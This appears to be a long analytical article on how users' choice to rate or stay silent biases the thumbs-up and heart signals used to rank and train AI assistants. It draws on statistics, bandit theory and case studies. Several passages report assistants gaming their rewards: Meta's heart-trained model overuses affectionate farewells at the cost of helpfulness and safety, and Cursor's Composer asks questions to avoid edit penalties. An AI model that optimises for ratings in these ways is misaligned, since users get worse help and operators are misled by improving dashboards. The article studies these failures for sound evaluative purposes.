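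*Complete case logistic regression with a dichotomised continuous outcome* studies this problem, in which the chance of observing someone depends on a graded outcome that the analyst later splits into two categories. It reports very little bias in the odds ratio when the dependence is weak, even if most of the data are missing. The bias grows as the dependence strengthens. The dependence is strong in the table above, where furious users rate six times as often as users who are merely let down.

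A is the better style only if the goal is to satisfy as many people as possible. In the table, B has more than twice as many delighted users as A and a third as many furious ones. An operator who cares about how strongly users feel might therefore prefer B, and choosing by the ratings would then be correct.

Differences in topic can also make κ differ between the two styles. In the earlier split between coders and other users, κ was 1 for both styles within each group, but pooling the groups gave 2.5 for A and 0.5 for B. An operator who relies on equal κ must therefore state the level at which it holds, such as within each group or across all users, and compare the styles at that level.

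### Other ways to score the log

The odds rule applies to the share of thumbs-up among ratings. Operators also use scores that count replies that users didn't rate, and those scores fail under different conditions.

Counting silence as zero, as Meta did with hearts, gives each style the score q·r1, its thumbs-up per reply. How often dissatisfied users rate then has no effect on the score. But B scores higher than A if B's satisfied users rate more than 0.7/0.6 ≈ 1.17 times as often as A's, and in the example they rate twice as often.

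Subtracting thumbs-down from thumbs-up gives q·r1 − (1 − q)·r0 per reply. This score is always higher for the better style if both rating probabilities are the same for the two styles, but it may not be if only κ is the same. The table shows which style ranks higher on each score under five sets of rating habits. In all five, A satisfies 70% of users and B satisfies 60%.

| Rating habits | Thumbs-up share of ratings | Thumbs-up per 1,000 replies | Thumbs-up minus thumbs-down per 1,000 |
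|---|---|---|---|
| r1 = 0.02 and r0 = 0.05 for both | A, 48% to 37.5% | A, 14 to 12 | A, −1 to −8 |
| The same, but all B's users rate 1.5 times as often | A, 48% to 37.5% | B, 18 to 14 | A, −1 to −12 |
| Satisfaction has no effect; 2% rate A and 6% rate B | A, 70% to 60% | B, 36 to 14 | B, 12 to 8 |
| r1 = 0.02 for both; r0 = 0.05 for A and 0.02 for B | B, 60% to 48% | A, 14 to 12 | B, 4 to −1 |
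| As in the example | B, 75% to 48% | B, 24 to 14 | B, 16 to −1 |

In the third row, ratings are missing at random given the style, which is the easy case for a bandit that ignores silent replies. Both scores that count silence still choose B, but only because it attracts more clicks. In the fourth row, counting silence as zero gives the right answer, while ignoring it gives the wrong one. No score picks the right answer under all five sets of habits. In the last row, all three scores agree on the wrong answer. They are all computed from the same clicks, so an operator shouldn't treat their agreement as confirmation.

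Satisfied users seem to rate some kinds of reply more often than others. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that people copy a useful factual answer into a document but rarely copy a chatty one, however much they liked it. Wang and colleagues hid labels in three public datasets to imitate this kind of feedback, then trained a model that treated every reply without a positive signal as bad. Its scores explained 12%, 15% and 55% of the variation in the true labels, compared with 31%, 52% and 79% for a model that allowed for differences in how often people react. These low figures don't prove that the ranking is wrong, because a model that scored every reply too low by the same factor would also get low figures but rank the replies correctly. But Wang and colleagues also used each model to train an assistant, and on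 a test of harmful requests, the assistant trained with the uncorrected model scored 0.84 for safety, while the other scored 0.93.

Meta has seen this effect in its products. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users often gave no thumbs-up when the model asked a clarifying question and gave it to the final answer instead, so a model trained to predict thumbs-up favored long answers over clarifying questions. Han and colleagues found that messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. After training on hearts, their assistant asked about half as many follow-up questions. Users may like goodbyes twice as much, but if they merely tend to react at the end of a conversation, the twofold difference in hearts is far larger than the 1.17-fold difference that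 was enough to reverse the order of A and B.

Subtracting thumbs-down can instead push a model towards replies that nobody rates. A style that nobody rated would score zero, which beats A's −1, however bad the replies were. The coding company Cursor had a similar problem. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that their model, Composer, earned part of its reward from the edits it made. It learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, since it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. The team noticed the number of edits falling and changed the reward. Rewards therefore discouraged clarifying questions at Meta, where silence counted as a failure, but encouraged them at Cursor, where avoiding an edit avoided a penalty.

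### How a deployed assistant differs from the bandit

The analysis so far concerns which style the ratings favour. The operator's loss from following those ratings also depends on how the assistant learns, and few assistants learn like the bandit algorithms in the theorems.

| | Bandit in the theorems | Deployed assistant | Effect on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Chooses before every reply | Changes at each release | Doesn't remove or cap it; it continues until a later release corrects it |
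| Reach of a rating | One option | Similar prompts and replies, through a reward model | Can remove bias that comes from the prompt; spreads bias that comes from the reply |
| Freedom to move | Unlimited | Penalty for leaving a reference model | Caps the loss per reply while the reference stays fixed |
| Goal | Ratings only | Ratings plus other signals | Removes it if the other signals are sound and weigh enough |
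| Users | Never change | Come, go and change habits | Can hide it, start it or end it |

**Periodic retraining.** Of the deployed systems in these sources, Cursor's is the closest to the bandit. It can release a new version every five hours, trained on responses to the current one. Nie and colleagues released eight versions in about nine months, each after a week-long test. At a million replies a day, a wrong switch to style B would leave about 21,000 fewer users satisfied over five hours and three million fewer over a month. Faster releases limit this damage only if the next release corrects the mistake, which it won't do if the new ratings have the same bias.

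Retraining on old logs also risks leaving a mistake undiscovered, because an operator who switches entirely to the winner stops collecting ratings on the loser. UCB avoids this by continuing to try the apparently worse option. Suppose the first log has 30 ratings for each style and satisfaction has no effect on who rates. B would still look better about one time in five, by luck, and the operator might never find out. Language models vary their replies, though, so the model would probably still give some A-like answers. Old logs can also be less useful for training. When Nie and colleagues trained the same model on prompts from the latest version's traffic instead of earlier versions', the depth of user engagement was 10.6% higher.

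Assistants receive too many different prompts for companies to keep a separate average rating for each. Companies instead train a reward model, which predicts the rating of any reply to any prompt, and then train the assistant to score well on it. Han and colleagues generated four replies to each prompt and trained on the one with the highest score. If coders rarely rate anything, the predicted chance of a heart is lower for all four replies to a coder's prompt, but the same reply still scores highest. A reward model that had learned the rating habits of coders and other users separately would score style A higher for both groups, which would remove the topic bias that misled the simple bandit.

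Bias that comes from the reply itself doesn't cancel. If satisfied users give warm replies hearts and dissatisfied users stay silent, the reward model learns to score warm replies higher, even for prompts nobody has rated. The reward model can also learn very little about quality. Nie and colleagues found that the ratio of positive to negative ratings differed so much between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation, that their model could predict ratings from the type of use instead of the quality of the reply.

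Bandit theory has a rough counterpart to the flip threshold for learners that generalise in this way. *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2023) studies a learner that predicts rewards from d features with a formula that may be wrong by up to ζ. If ζ is below roughly Δ/√d, where Δ is the smallest gap between the best option and another, the usual regret bound still holds. Above that level, efficient learning is impossible in general. With 100 features and a ten-point gap, the tolerable error is about one point. This limit is for the worst case, and larger errors can be harmless. When κ was 2.5 for both styles, the errors were 22 points but the ranking did not change, because both errors went in the same direction.

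**A penalty for moving away.** Training usually subtracts a penalty, based on a measure called KL divergence, that grows as the assistant's replies become less like those of a reference model. The balance between reward and penalty has a simple solution:

new odds of using B = old odds × exp((reward of B − reward of A) / β),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Take the thumbs-up share as the reward, so that B leads by 0.75 − 0.48 = 0.27, and start from a model that uses each style half the time. With β = 0.5, training raises B's share to 63%. That loses 63,000 satisfied users per million replies, compared with 50,000 before training and 100,000 with no penalty. The penalty limits the rate of loss, but the total still grows in proportion to traffic.

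The limit holds only if the reference model stays fixed. If each release becomes the reference for the next, B's odds are multiplied by the same factor each time, and its share would be 74% after two releases, 94% after five and 99.5% after ten. Within a training run, Nie and colleagues use a moving average of the initial model and later checkpoints as the reference, so it lags behind the model. They also track how often the reward model prefers a new version to the old one, and aim to keep that below 65%. They adopted this threshold after version 12, which won 70.7% of comparisons on user traffic while engagement depth fell by 2.9%.

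**Other reward signals.** Companies usually combine ratings with other rewards, as OpenAI did for GPT-4o. Suppose a second signal measured satisfaction correctly, giving A a lead of 0.10, and the operator took a weighted average of that signal and the thumbs-up share. A would score higher if the thumbs-up share had less than 27% of the weight. A learner with no penalty for moving away from its starting policy would then choose A every time, eliminating the loss. Above 27%, it would choose B every time, and the second signal would make no difference.

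Real rewards don't share a scale, so nobody can work out such a threshold from the weights. Han and colleagues gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7, safety 0.3 and hearts up to 0.3. They trained each goal on its own set of prompts, so helpfulness and hearts were never weighed directly against each other on the same reply. With hearts weighted at 0.3, users gave 28% more hearts, and the score from a reward model trained on expert judgements of helpfulness fell by 16%. At a weight of 0.1, the changes were 9.7% and 4%. Nie and colleagues kept predicted thumbs-up out of reinforcement learning and used it only to help choose training examples.

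**Changing users.** The theorems assume that the satisfied rate and rating habits for each option never change. In a deployed assistant, both can drift across the flip threshold in either direction, so a correct ranking may later become wrong. Preferences can shift quickly. One of Nie and colleagues' reward models, trained on annotators' choices up to September 2024, picked the preferred reply in live chats from the next three batches only 50% to 51% of the time, no better than guessing.

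A learner's own choices can also cause the drift. *On Mitigating Affinity Bias through Bandits with Evolving Biased Feedback* (2025) simulates feedback that depends on an option's share of earlier choices. The options have true success rates of 0.4 and 0.6. If the worse one starts with 40 of 50 earlier choices, its apparent rate is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, against 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for the better one. UCB and other standard algorithms that ignore this effect can have linear regret. Something similar could happen to an assistant if people who dislike style B stop using it. Measured satisfaction with B would rise because the log would no longer include the people who had left.

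### Which parts of the theory carry over

The loss from a reply in the worse style is the same whether a bandit or a year of retraining chose that style. The two-worlds proof also applies to retraining, provided the operator uses only the ratings and silences, because it doesn't depend on how the learner works. A reward model and a penalty are only further steps in processing the same data. The proof no longer applies if the operator uses annotators or surveys silent users, because these bring in new information.

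The √T rates don't carry over to a deployed assistant, so an operator has no basis for using them to forecast losses. Mahrooghi and colleagues prove them for a fixed set of options with fixed probabilities and a fresh choice in every round. Even within bandit theory, a modest change can alter the rate. *The price of unfairness in linear bandits with biased feedback* (Gaucher, Carpentier and Giraud, 2022) considers a learner whose feedback is biased by an amount that depends on the option's group, and which can estimate that bias as it goes. In the worst case, its regret grows as T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring those factors and constants, that is 10,000 after a million rounds, compared with 1,000 for √T.

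### Why the dashboard improves

When the example's operator moves from A to B, the true odds of satisfaction fall by a factor of 1.56. κ also falls by a factor of 5, which on its own raises the odds of a thumbs-up fivefold. A dashboard of thumbs shows only the net effect, a 3.2-fold rise in the odds of a thumbs-up.

The dashboard improves because it measures ratings, and the learner chose B for its better ratings. As long as the learner is competent, the ratings on the dashboard will go up, whatever happens to satisfaction.

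A randomised test between the two styles wouldn't expose the problem if the operator compared them by thumbs. Randomisation makes the users who receive A and B comparable, but those users still decide whether to rate. With 100,000 replies in each style, B's thumbs-up share would exceed A's by more than 20 standard errors. Han and colleagues ran a test of this kind on at least a million prompts per version, and chance alone would almost never produce the 28% rise in hearts. They also found that, across ten earlier models, their reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the hearts users later gave. Both results are good evidence that the method increases hearts, but the 16% fall in the helpfulness score came from a measure that didn't depend on users choosing to react.

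## Finding out whether silent users are less satisfied

To correct a comparison between two styles, an operator needs some information about the silent users of each style. In the example, silent users are more satisfied than raters under style A but less satisfied under style B. Style A has 971,000 silent users, of whom 686,000 (71%) are satisfied, compared with 48% of raters. Style B has 968,000 silent users, of whom 576,000 (60%) are satisfied, compared with 75% of raters. An operator who checked only one style and assumed the same pattern held for the other would be wrong.

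### Why a better model of the log doesn't help

The two-worlds proof concerned a log of thumbs and silences. A statistician might hope to do better with more columns and a model of how satisfaction affects rating. Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, proved that this hope fails in general. For every MNAR model that fits a dataset, they construct a MAR model that fits it exactly as well. For a log in which only the rating can be missing, the construction goes like this:

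1. Fit a model in which satisfaction affects who rates.
2. Split the fitted model into three parts: how often users rate, what the raters click, and how satisfied the silent users are.
3. Keep the first two parts. Replace the third with the satisfaction of raters who have the same recorded facts.
4. Compare the two models' fit to the log. It is identical, because the log contains no information about the part that changed.

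For style A, the construction starts with 71% of silent users satisfied and changes that figure to 48%. The two models differ by 217,000 in the number of satisfied users, but both predict 14,000 thumbs-up, 15,000 thumbs-down and 971,000 silences.

Analysts have published tests of MAR against MNAR, but Molenberghs and colleagues point out that such a test is valid only if its MNAR model is correct. Suppose users rate replies from one to five stars, and the model assumes that satisfaction follows a bell curve. If the log has few low ratings, an analyst using the test will conclude that unhappy users stayed silent. But perhaps few users were unhappy and the true curve is lopsided. The analyst would then have rejected MAR because of a wrong assumption about the curve's shape.

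An operator therefore needs either answers from silent users or an assumption from outside the log, such as a shadow variable. Researchers have used both on older platforms.

### Silent buyers on eBay

On eBay, buyers and sellers could rate each other, so when a buyer stayed silent, the seller had often rated the same deal. Dellarocas and Wood (2006), in *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, used both sides' ratings and silences to estimate how silent traders felt. Their data covered 51,062 rare-coin auctions from 2002. Buyers rated 68% of the deals, and 99% of their ratings were positive.

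In the raw counts, buyers stayed silent in 26% of the deals that sellers rated positively and in about 70% of those that sellers rated negatively. This suggests that buyers are more likely to stay silent when a deal goes badly. But four in five negative comments from sellers were about buyers who never paid, so many of these silent buyers had backed out and had no purchase to judge.

Dellarocas and Wood assume that traders either report their experience honestly or say nothing. Traders who report give a positive rating for a good experience, a neutral rating for a mildly bad one, and a negative rating for a very bad one. In the simplest model, a trader's decision whether to rate also doesn't depend on the partner's rating. The partner's rating then works like a shadow variable and supplies the extra equations needed to solve for the rating probabilities. Dellarocas and Wood prove that the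 equations have no unique solution without restrictions of this kind.

Traders did respond to each other's ratings. After a positive rating from the seller, satisfied buyers left feedback at about 3.3 times their earlier rate, while mildly dissatisfied buyers' rate fell by almost two-thirds. A second model allows for this by also using when each rating arrived. The table shows both models' estimates for buyers.

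| Buyer's experience | Share of buyers, simple model | Chance of rating, simple model | Share of buyers, timing model | Chance of rating before the seller has, timing model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 81.5% | 82% | 78.9% | 68% |
| Mildly bad | 17.4% | 2% | 20.4% | 3% |
| Very bad | 1.1% | 41% | 0.7% | 79% |

In the simple model, κ is about 0.05 when the two kinds of bad experience are combined, meaning a dissatisfied buyer was about twenty times less likely to rate than a satisfied one. That difference could turn 80% satisfaction into 99% positive ratings. In the timing model, however, the few buyers with very bad experiences may have been more likely to rate than satisfied buyers, though the estimate is imprecise (95% interval 52% to 97%).

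The estimate of how many buyers were mildly dissatisfied is fragile. In the timing model, it is about 10,400 people, inferred from only 163 neutral ratings. It also assumes that buyers rated honestly, so it would change if some disappointed buyers clicked "positive" to be polite.

Later evidence from eBay doesn't depend on that assumption. According to Digitopoly's *Fixing the Reputation Score at ebay* (2014), a blog post about research by the economists Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis, eBay had 44 million US transactions in October 2011. Buyers left negative feedback on 0.39% of them, but 1% led to a formal dispute, so most disputed transactions cannot have received negative feedback.

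Nosko and Tadelis divided each seller's positive ratings by the seller's total sales, so every silent buyer lowered the score. In a field experiment, they then had eBay's search results show some buyers more of the high-scoring sellers, and those buyers were more likely to return to the site. This is stronger evidence than showing that the score fits old ratings better, because eBay could see whether buyers returned even if they had never rated anything.

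Their score counts silence as zero, as Meta's use of hearts does, so it relies on satisfied people rating every option about equally often. That is more plausible when the options are sellers who all ship parcels than when they are an assistant's clarifying question and its final answer.

Biased ratings can also remain useful. *Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2024) models eBay with rating bias, using company data and a survey to set the parameters. In that model, buyers can correctly identify a seller's type more than 95% of the time after 25 transactions. By the odds rule, this is possible even when κ is very low, provided κ is similar for all sellers.

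### Songs that listeners didn't choose to rate

In *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012) recruited listeners of Yahoo's internet radio service, LaunchCast, over three weeks in 2006. They asked each listener to rate ten songs chosen at random from a list of 1,000. For 5,400 listeners, they compared these ratings with the ones the same people had already given to songs on the list that they had chosen to rate. Four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer for the random songs.

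Informative silence explains only part of that gap, because listeners could also steer their station towards music they liked and so heard more of it. Every user in an assistant's log has received the reply in question, so a similar comparison would be less biased in this way.

A survey of the same listeners isolates the decision to rate. The table shows, for each feeling about a song, how many listeners said they rated such songs "very often".

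| Feeling about the song | Rate such songs "very often" |
|---|---|
| Love | 94% |
| Like | 73% |
| Neutral | 37% |
| Don't like | 64% |
| Hate | 78% |

When asked directly, 65% of listeners surveyed said that their preferences affected whether they rated a song. These answers are self-reported, and Marlin and colleagues don't consider the comparison of ratings conclusive either, since MAR might still hold in a richer model. They do rule out the explanation that people answer differently in a survey. About 1,700 of the survey ratings were for songs that the listener had already rated in normal use, and the two ratings mostly agreed.

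Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2011), in *Recommender Systems*, attribute the pattern to listeners' incentives. Rating was the only way listeners could influence which songs came next, so they had good reason to rate songs they loved or hated and little reason to rate the rest. The researchers expect the bias to take a different form where incentives differ.

The same paper describes how testing on a biased log can fail to reveal the bias. If users rated only the songs they would give five stars, a model trained on those ratings would predict five stars for everything. A test on held-out ratings from the same log would then find no errors, even if users would give every unrated song one star. Marlin and Zemel (2009), in *Collaborative Prediction and Ranking with Non-Random Missing Data*, therefore tested their methods on the randomly chosen songs. On those songs, two methods that allowed the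 chance of a rating to depend on its value predicted ratings and ranked songs better than standard methods. An assistant's operator could similarly test a reward model on replies picked at random for rating. Meta's comparison of predicted and actual hearts was not a test of this kind.

### Complaining or leaving

The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between complaining about a bad product, which he called voice, and leaving, which he called exit. Digitopoly applies the idea to eBay, where complaining was risky because a seller might harass or sue the buyer. For an assistant, κ tends to be above 1 if dissatisfied users complain by clicking thumbs-down and below 1 if they leave.

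Assistants don't retaliate against users who rate them badly, so the main reason for a low κ on eBay is absent. But the main reason LaunchCast users had for rating bad items is also weak here, because a thumbs-down usually does nothing for the user who gives it. An annoyed user might type "that's wrong" instead of clicking thumbs-down, since typing may get a better answer straight away. Another might click it because the failure was infuriating. The eBay estimates suggest that both silence and complaints can happen on one platform, with mildly disappointed users staying silent and severely disappointed users complaining.

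Published figures for assistants don't show which response is more common. Morandi and Viswanathan write that explicit feedback often covers less than a few percent of interactions, but they assume, without measuring it, that dissatisfied users rate more. The thumbs-up share alone isn't enough to determine κ either. The 79.8% positive share among rated Claude conversations would correspond to 91% satisfaction if κ were 2.5 and to 66% if it were 0.5.

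### Checks an operator can run

An operator can check for informative silence in at least five ways. The table lists the results to expect from each check if it works as intended. The operator should run each check separately for every style.

| Check | Silence unrelated to satisfaction | Silent users happier than raters (κ above 1) | Silent users less happy than raters (κ below 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
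| Ask a random sample of users to rate | Same thumbs-up share as without asking | Higher share | Lower share |
| Go back to silent users and ask | Same satisfied rate as raters | Higher rate | Lower rate |
| Compare early and late ratings | No trend | Later ratings more positive | Later ratings more negative |
| Compare later behaviour | Silent users return and rephrase as often as raters | Return more, rephrase less | Return less, rephrase more |
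| Read the user's next message | Complaints equally common after rated and unrated replies | Fewer complaints after unrated replies | More complaints after unrated replies |

In a **randomised request**, the operator picks replies at random and asks the user to rate each one on the spot. Suppose that, when asked, 40% of satisfied users and 50% of dissatisfied users respond, regardless of style. The thumbs-up share would then be 65% for style A, up from 48% without asking, and 55% for style B, down from 75%. Neither figure equals the true satisfied rate, but A now ranks above B. A few hundred answers per style would be enough to detect differences this large.

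The operator sends the request to users at random, so those who get it are on average as satisfied as those who don't. If the thumbs-up share differs between the two groups, satisfaction affects who rates in at least one of them, provided the request doesn't change the ratings people give. The operator can test that condition as Marlin and colleagues did, by asking some people about replies they have already rated and comparing the answers.

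An unchanged share is much weaker evidence. If the request made each of style A's users ten times as likely to rate, 20% of satisfied users and 50% of dissatisfied users would respond. The thumbs-up share would still be 48%, because κ would still be 2.5. Only a high response rate limits how far the remaining silent users could differ.

**Going back to silent users.** The operator can instead draw a random sample of unrated replies, show each one to its user again and ask for an opinion. If everyone answered, 71% would say they were satisfied with style A and 60% with style B. Dividing the odds of satisfaction among silent users by the odds of a thumbs-up among raters would then give a κ of 2.6 for A and 0.49 for B, close to the true values of 2.5 and 0.5. The estimates are slightly off because the silent group excludes the few people who rated.

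This check is most likely to fail where κ is below 1, because the users whose answers matter most may have stopped using the product. Suppose dissatisfied silent users of style B were half as likely to answer as satisfied ones. Then 75% of the answers would be favourable, the same as among raters. The operator would conclude that silence carries no information about B, although silent users are 15 points less satisfied than raters. An email might reach some people who no longer open the app, and the operator should report how many never answered.

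**Early and late ratings.** Survey researchers sometimes treat people who answer late as a rough guide to those who never answer. Suppose 45% of style A's immediate ratings were positive, compared with 60% of those given only after a reminder. This would suggest that users who never responded were even happier with it.

Delay can have other causes, though. Dellarocas and Wood found that neutral and negative ratings on eBay came later than positive ones, which they attribute to the late parcels and long exchanges that problem deals involve before either side gives up. Someone who asks an assistant for code may likewise discover a bug hours later. The late rating then comes from a user who has learned more about the reply, so it is weak evidence about users who didn't feel strongly enough to rate. An operator could reduce this problem by asking all users for a rating the same length of time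 after the reply and varying only the number of reminders.

**Later behaviour.** The operator can see which users come back, including those who didn't rate. Suppose 80% of satisfied users return within a week, compared with 50% of dissatisfied ones. Then 64% of style A's raters would return, compared with 71% of its silent users, which would suggest that the silent users are more satisfied. But people who rate may be more committed to the product and return more often for that reason, which could hide or reverse the difference.

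Comparing the styles avoids that problem. If the operator assigns styles at random and counts everyone, 71% of style A's users return and 68% of style B's do. If A has the higher return rate but B has the higher thumbs-up share, that would be a clear warning. It wouldn't prove that A satisfies more people, since some users return only because the previous answer didn't solve their problem.

Rephrasing is a more immediate signal than return visits. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (Chen, Gul and colleagues, 2024) lists rewording a request, showing frustration and switching to another task as signs that a model has failed. It also lists moving on to the next objective as a sign of success, so a change of subject could indicate either. Return visits and rephrasing are still only extra columns in the log, so Molenberghs and colleagues' theorem still applies. The operator has to assume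 that these behaviours reflect satisfaction in the same way for silent users as for raters.

### Feedback in the next message

Many users who never click a thumb comment on a reply in their next message. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied when users do this in two public collections of conversations. WildChat contains conversations between GPT models and people who got free access in return for sharing their logs. LMSYS comes from a site where people compare models, so its users are often testing them.

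Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 108 conversations. Feedback was common, and more so later in a conversation:

| User message | LMSYS, messages with feedback | WildChat, messages with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 43 of 74 | 30 of 34 |
| Third | 26 of 32 | 24 of 30 |
| Fourth | 13 of 17 | 26 of 29 |
| Fifth or later | 24 of 25 | 85 of 86 |

Most of the feedback was negative and praise was rare, which gives some support to the idea that dissatisfied users speak up more, at least in writing. But the paper defines negative feedback broadly enough to include requests for missing information. In one of its examples, a user asks the model to label the y-axis of a plot. That user would count as dissatisfied even if they were happy with the plot and only wanted one more thing.

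The rates are also too high to apply to ordinary traffic. The LMSYS conversations came from an earlier dataset whose annotators had labelled only messages that contained feedback, so the sample favours conversations with feedback. Every conversation in the table has at least two user messages, which excludes people who left after the first reply, whether satisfied or not. Only 17 of the 74 LMSYS conversations were still going by the fourth message, and people who stay that long may do so because they haven't yet got what they want.

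Chen and colleagues met the same problem in an experiment where a model learned from people's follow-up messages. Paid workers described abstract shapes for the model to pick out, and over six rounds of training its success rate rose from 31% to 82%. The researchers had to leave out the model's last action in each game because no message followed it. They lost little by doing so because a game ended only when the model succeeded or ran out of turns. But an assistant's users can leave at any time, so the last reply in a conversation may be the reason they left.

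Positive feedback does not come from a random sample of prompts either. In both collections, prompts that led to it were slightly more toxic than random ones. When Liu and colleagues read examples, they found users praising the model for going along with inappropriate requests, and in LMSYS many were encouraging it to do something harmful. Refusals did not explain the negative feedback, because they made up less than 3% of replies in every group and were about equally common whether the feedback was positive, negative or absent.

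Reading messages at scale adds another source of error. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to find feedback in the fully labelled conversations. It found 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged actually contained any. Newer models may do better, but an operator should check a sample by hand for each style, since a polite complaint is probably easier to miss than an angry one.

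Even interpreting every follow-up message correctly can't correct for users who never write back. Suppose 30% of users are dissatisfied with replies in style A and 40% with replies in style B. A's failures are more annoying, so 60% of its dissatisfied users complain in their next message, compared with 20% of B's, and the rest don't write back. For either style, 40% of satisfied users carry on with another request. Complaints would then make up 39% of the messages that follow style A and 25% of those that follow style B, so B would again look better even though it dissatisfies more users. Dividing complaints by all replies gives 18% for A and 8% for B, which still favors B. To correct this, the operator would need to ask a random sample of the users whose conversations ended with the reply whether they were satisfied.

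## Checking refusals, failed replies and discarded records

The checks above look for users who had an opinion but didn't share it. Feedback can also be missing because of what the assistant did. It may have refused the request, produced broken output, or exceeded a length limit, which led the operator to discard the record. Users' rating habits mostly change for reasons unrelated to training, but training is meant to change the assistant's behavior. If some kinds of failure never reach the training data, training can make them more common.

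### Hidden rewards are not zeros

*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) studies a formal version of this problem. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the learner sees a reward after every action. Here, a "monitor" either shows the reward or hides it, and the learner's own actions can affect which. In the paper's example, a human supervisor leaves and the learner stops seeing rewards, but the task hasn't changed, and the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present.

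This theory gives a hidden reward its own symbol to distinguish it from a reward of 0. *Beyond Optimism* (2024), an earlier paper on the same framework, contrasts hidden rewards with sparse rewards, where most rewards are zero but the learner sees every one. It is easy to lose this distinction in a training file, where the operator must either enter a number for the missing reward or leave the row out. Meta entered a number for its hearts, and Cursor left rows out when training its coding model, Composer.

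Dropping records can reverse a ranking even if every user rates. Suppose style A satisfies 70% of users and style B satisfies 60%, or 600,000 of every million. Of B's 400,000 dissatisfied users, 200,000 got a reply that broke halfway, and the operator drops those records. B then scores 75%, because all 600,000 satisfied users are among the remaining 800,000 records. Dropping about 143,000 of the broken replies would have produced a tie. If A satisfied 61% of users instead, a tie would have required dropping only about 1.6% of B's replies, all of them broken.

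Kazemipour and colleagues' algorithm first tries to observe every reward it can, then assumes the worst about any it has never seen. This protects the learner from very bad unseen rewards, but sometimes makes it miss very good ones. For an assistant, the worst-case assumption suits broken replies, since no user wants one. It doesn't suit refusals, because an assistant that learned to treat every unrated refusal as the worst possible outcome would end up agreeing to harmful requests.

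### Refusals in Meta's heart data

Meta's labels pushed in that direction. Every reply without a heart counted as 0, so nearly all refusals got a 0. Most other replies did too, but a user who likes a poem might give it a heart, while hardly anyone does that for a refusal, even one they would call reasonable if asked. Scoring silence as 0 therefore underrates refusals more than other replies.

Han and colleagues used a small safety classifier to remove training examples that led their reward model to give valid refusals low scores. This barely helped, so they did little filtering and relied on a separate safety reward to protect refusals. They don't explain why filtering helped so little, but the model had mostly learned to reward tone. Its highest-scoring replies were often warm, emotional farewells, and it was poor at telling factual replies from false ones. Such a model would probably give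 a curt refusal a low score even if its training data contained no refusals.

This protection mattered because training used only the highest-scoring of four replies to each prompt. Suppose the assistant refuses a borderline request half the time, and the heart model always scores a refusal below an answer. All four replies would be refusals only one time in 16, so training would reinforce an answer 94% of the time. The safety reward applied to a different set of prompts, written to provoke harmful replies. When an ordinary user's prompt called for a refusal, the hearts task gave no credit for refusing, so the assistant had to apply what it had learned from the safety prompts.

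Meta compared three versions that differed only in the weight on hearts.

| | Hearts weighted 0 | Hearts weighted 0.1 | Hearts weighted 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in hearts from users | – | 9.7% | 28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on safety prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

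The rises in hearts are real but imprecise, with 95% intervals of about 1% to 19% and 19% to 37%.

The 4% and 16% falls in helpfulness mean little as percentages, because the zero point of such a score is arbitrary. The differences in score are more informative. Han and colleagues trained the helpfulness model on annotators' choices between pairs of replies, using a method in which the difference between two scores gives the odds that an annotator prefers one reply. A gap of 0.25 means that annotators would choose the reply from the version without hearts about 56% of the time. A gap of 0.07 means they would choose it about 52% of the time, so helpfulness fell only slightly at the lower weight.

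The safety figures show why an operator needs two refusal rates. At a weight of 0.1, the assistant broke the safety rules more often and wrongly refused less often, as would happen if it refused less in general. At 0.3, violations remained above their starting level while false refusals almost returned to theirs, so users got less safety with hardly any gain in access. These changes are small and need caution, because a rise of 1.4 points could be distinguished from chance only with more than about 4,000 test prompts.

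The version with the highest weight on hearts also overused sign-offs such as "bye, sending love!" In one conversation, a user typed gibberish several times, and the assistant said goodbye each time. These farewells account for only roughly 2 points of the 28% rise in hearts, because their share of replies rose by about two percentage points and they drew hearts at only twice the average rate. Most of the rest probably came from a more cheerful tone, since hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. A filter that removed the word "bye" would have left most of the change in place.

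When an assistant says goodbye too early, the user may not send the next message, which is where many users complain. Training on hearts could therefore also reduce the complaints that might have exposed the problem to the operator.

### What Meta's validation measured

Han and colleagues got the 0.95 correlation mentioned earlier by averaging the heart model's scores on 10,000 fixed prompts and comparing the averages with changes in how often users gave hearts in live tests. Even with only ten versions of the assistant, the 95% interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, which is strong evidence that the model predicts hearts.

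The ten versions had not trained directly on hearts, so the correlation alone doesn't show that the predictions stay accurate after such training. Later results suggest that they do. The heart model's average scores rose by 18% and 33% for the two versions trained on hearts, and the actual rises of 9.7% and 28% are consistent with those predictions, given the margins of error. But the test couldn't have warned Meta about the farewells, because users did give them more hearts. The heart model predicted hearts correctly throughout, but even perfect accuracy at this wouldn't show whether silent users were satisfied.

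Meta replies that hearts are a practical stand-in for satisfaction and that they correlate with whether users come back, which the company can observe for everyone. Han and colleagues compared new users' first-day reactions with whether they were still active 8 to 14 days later, adjusting for how much they had used the assistant on the first day. A rate of hearts 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. The same difference in the thumbs-up rate was associated with 5% higher odds, and in the thumbs-down rate with 7% lower odds.

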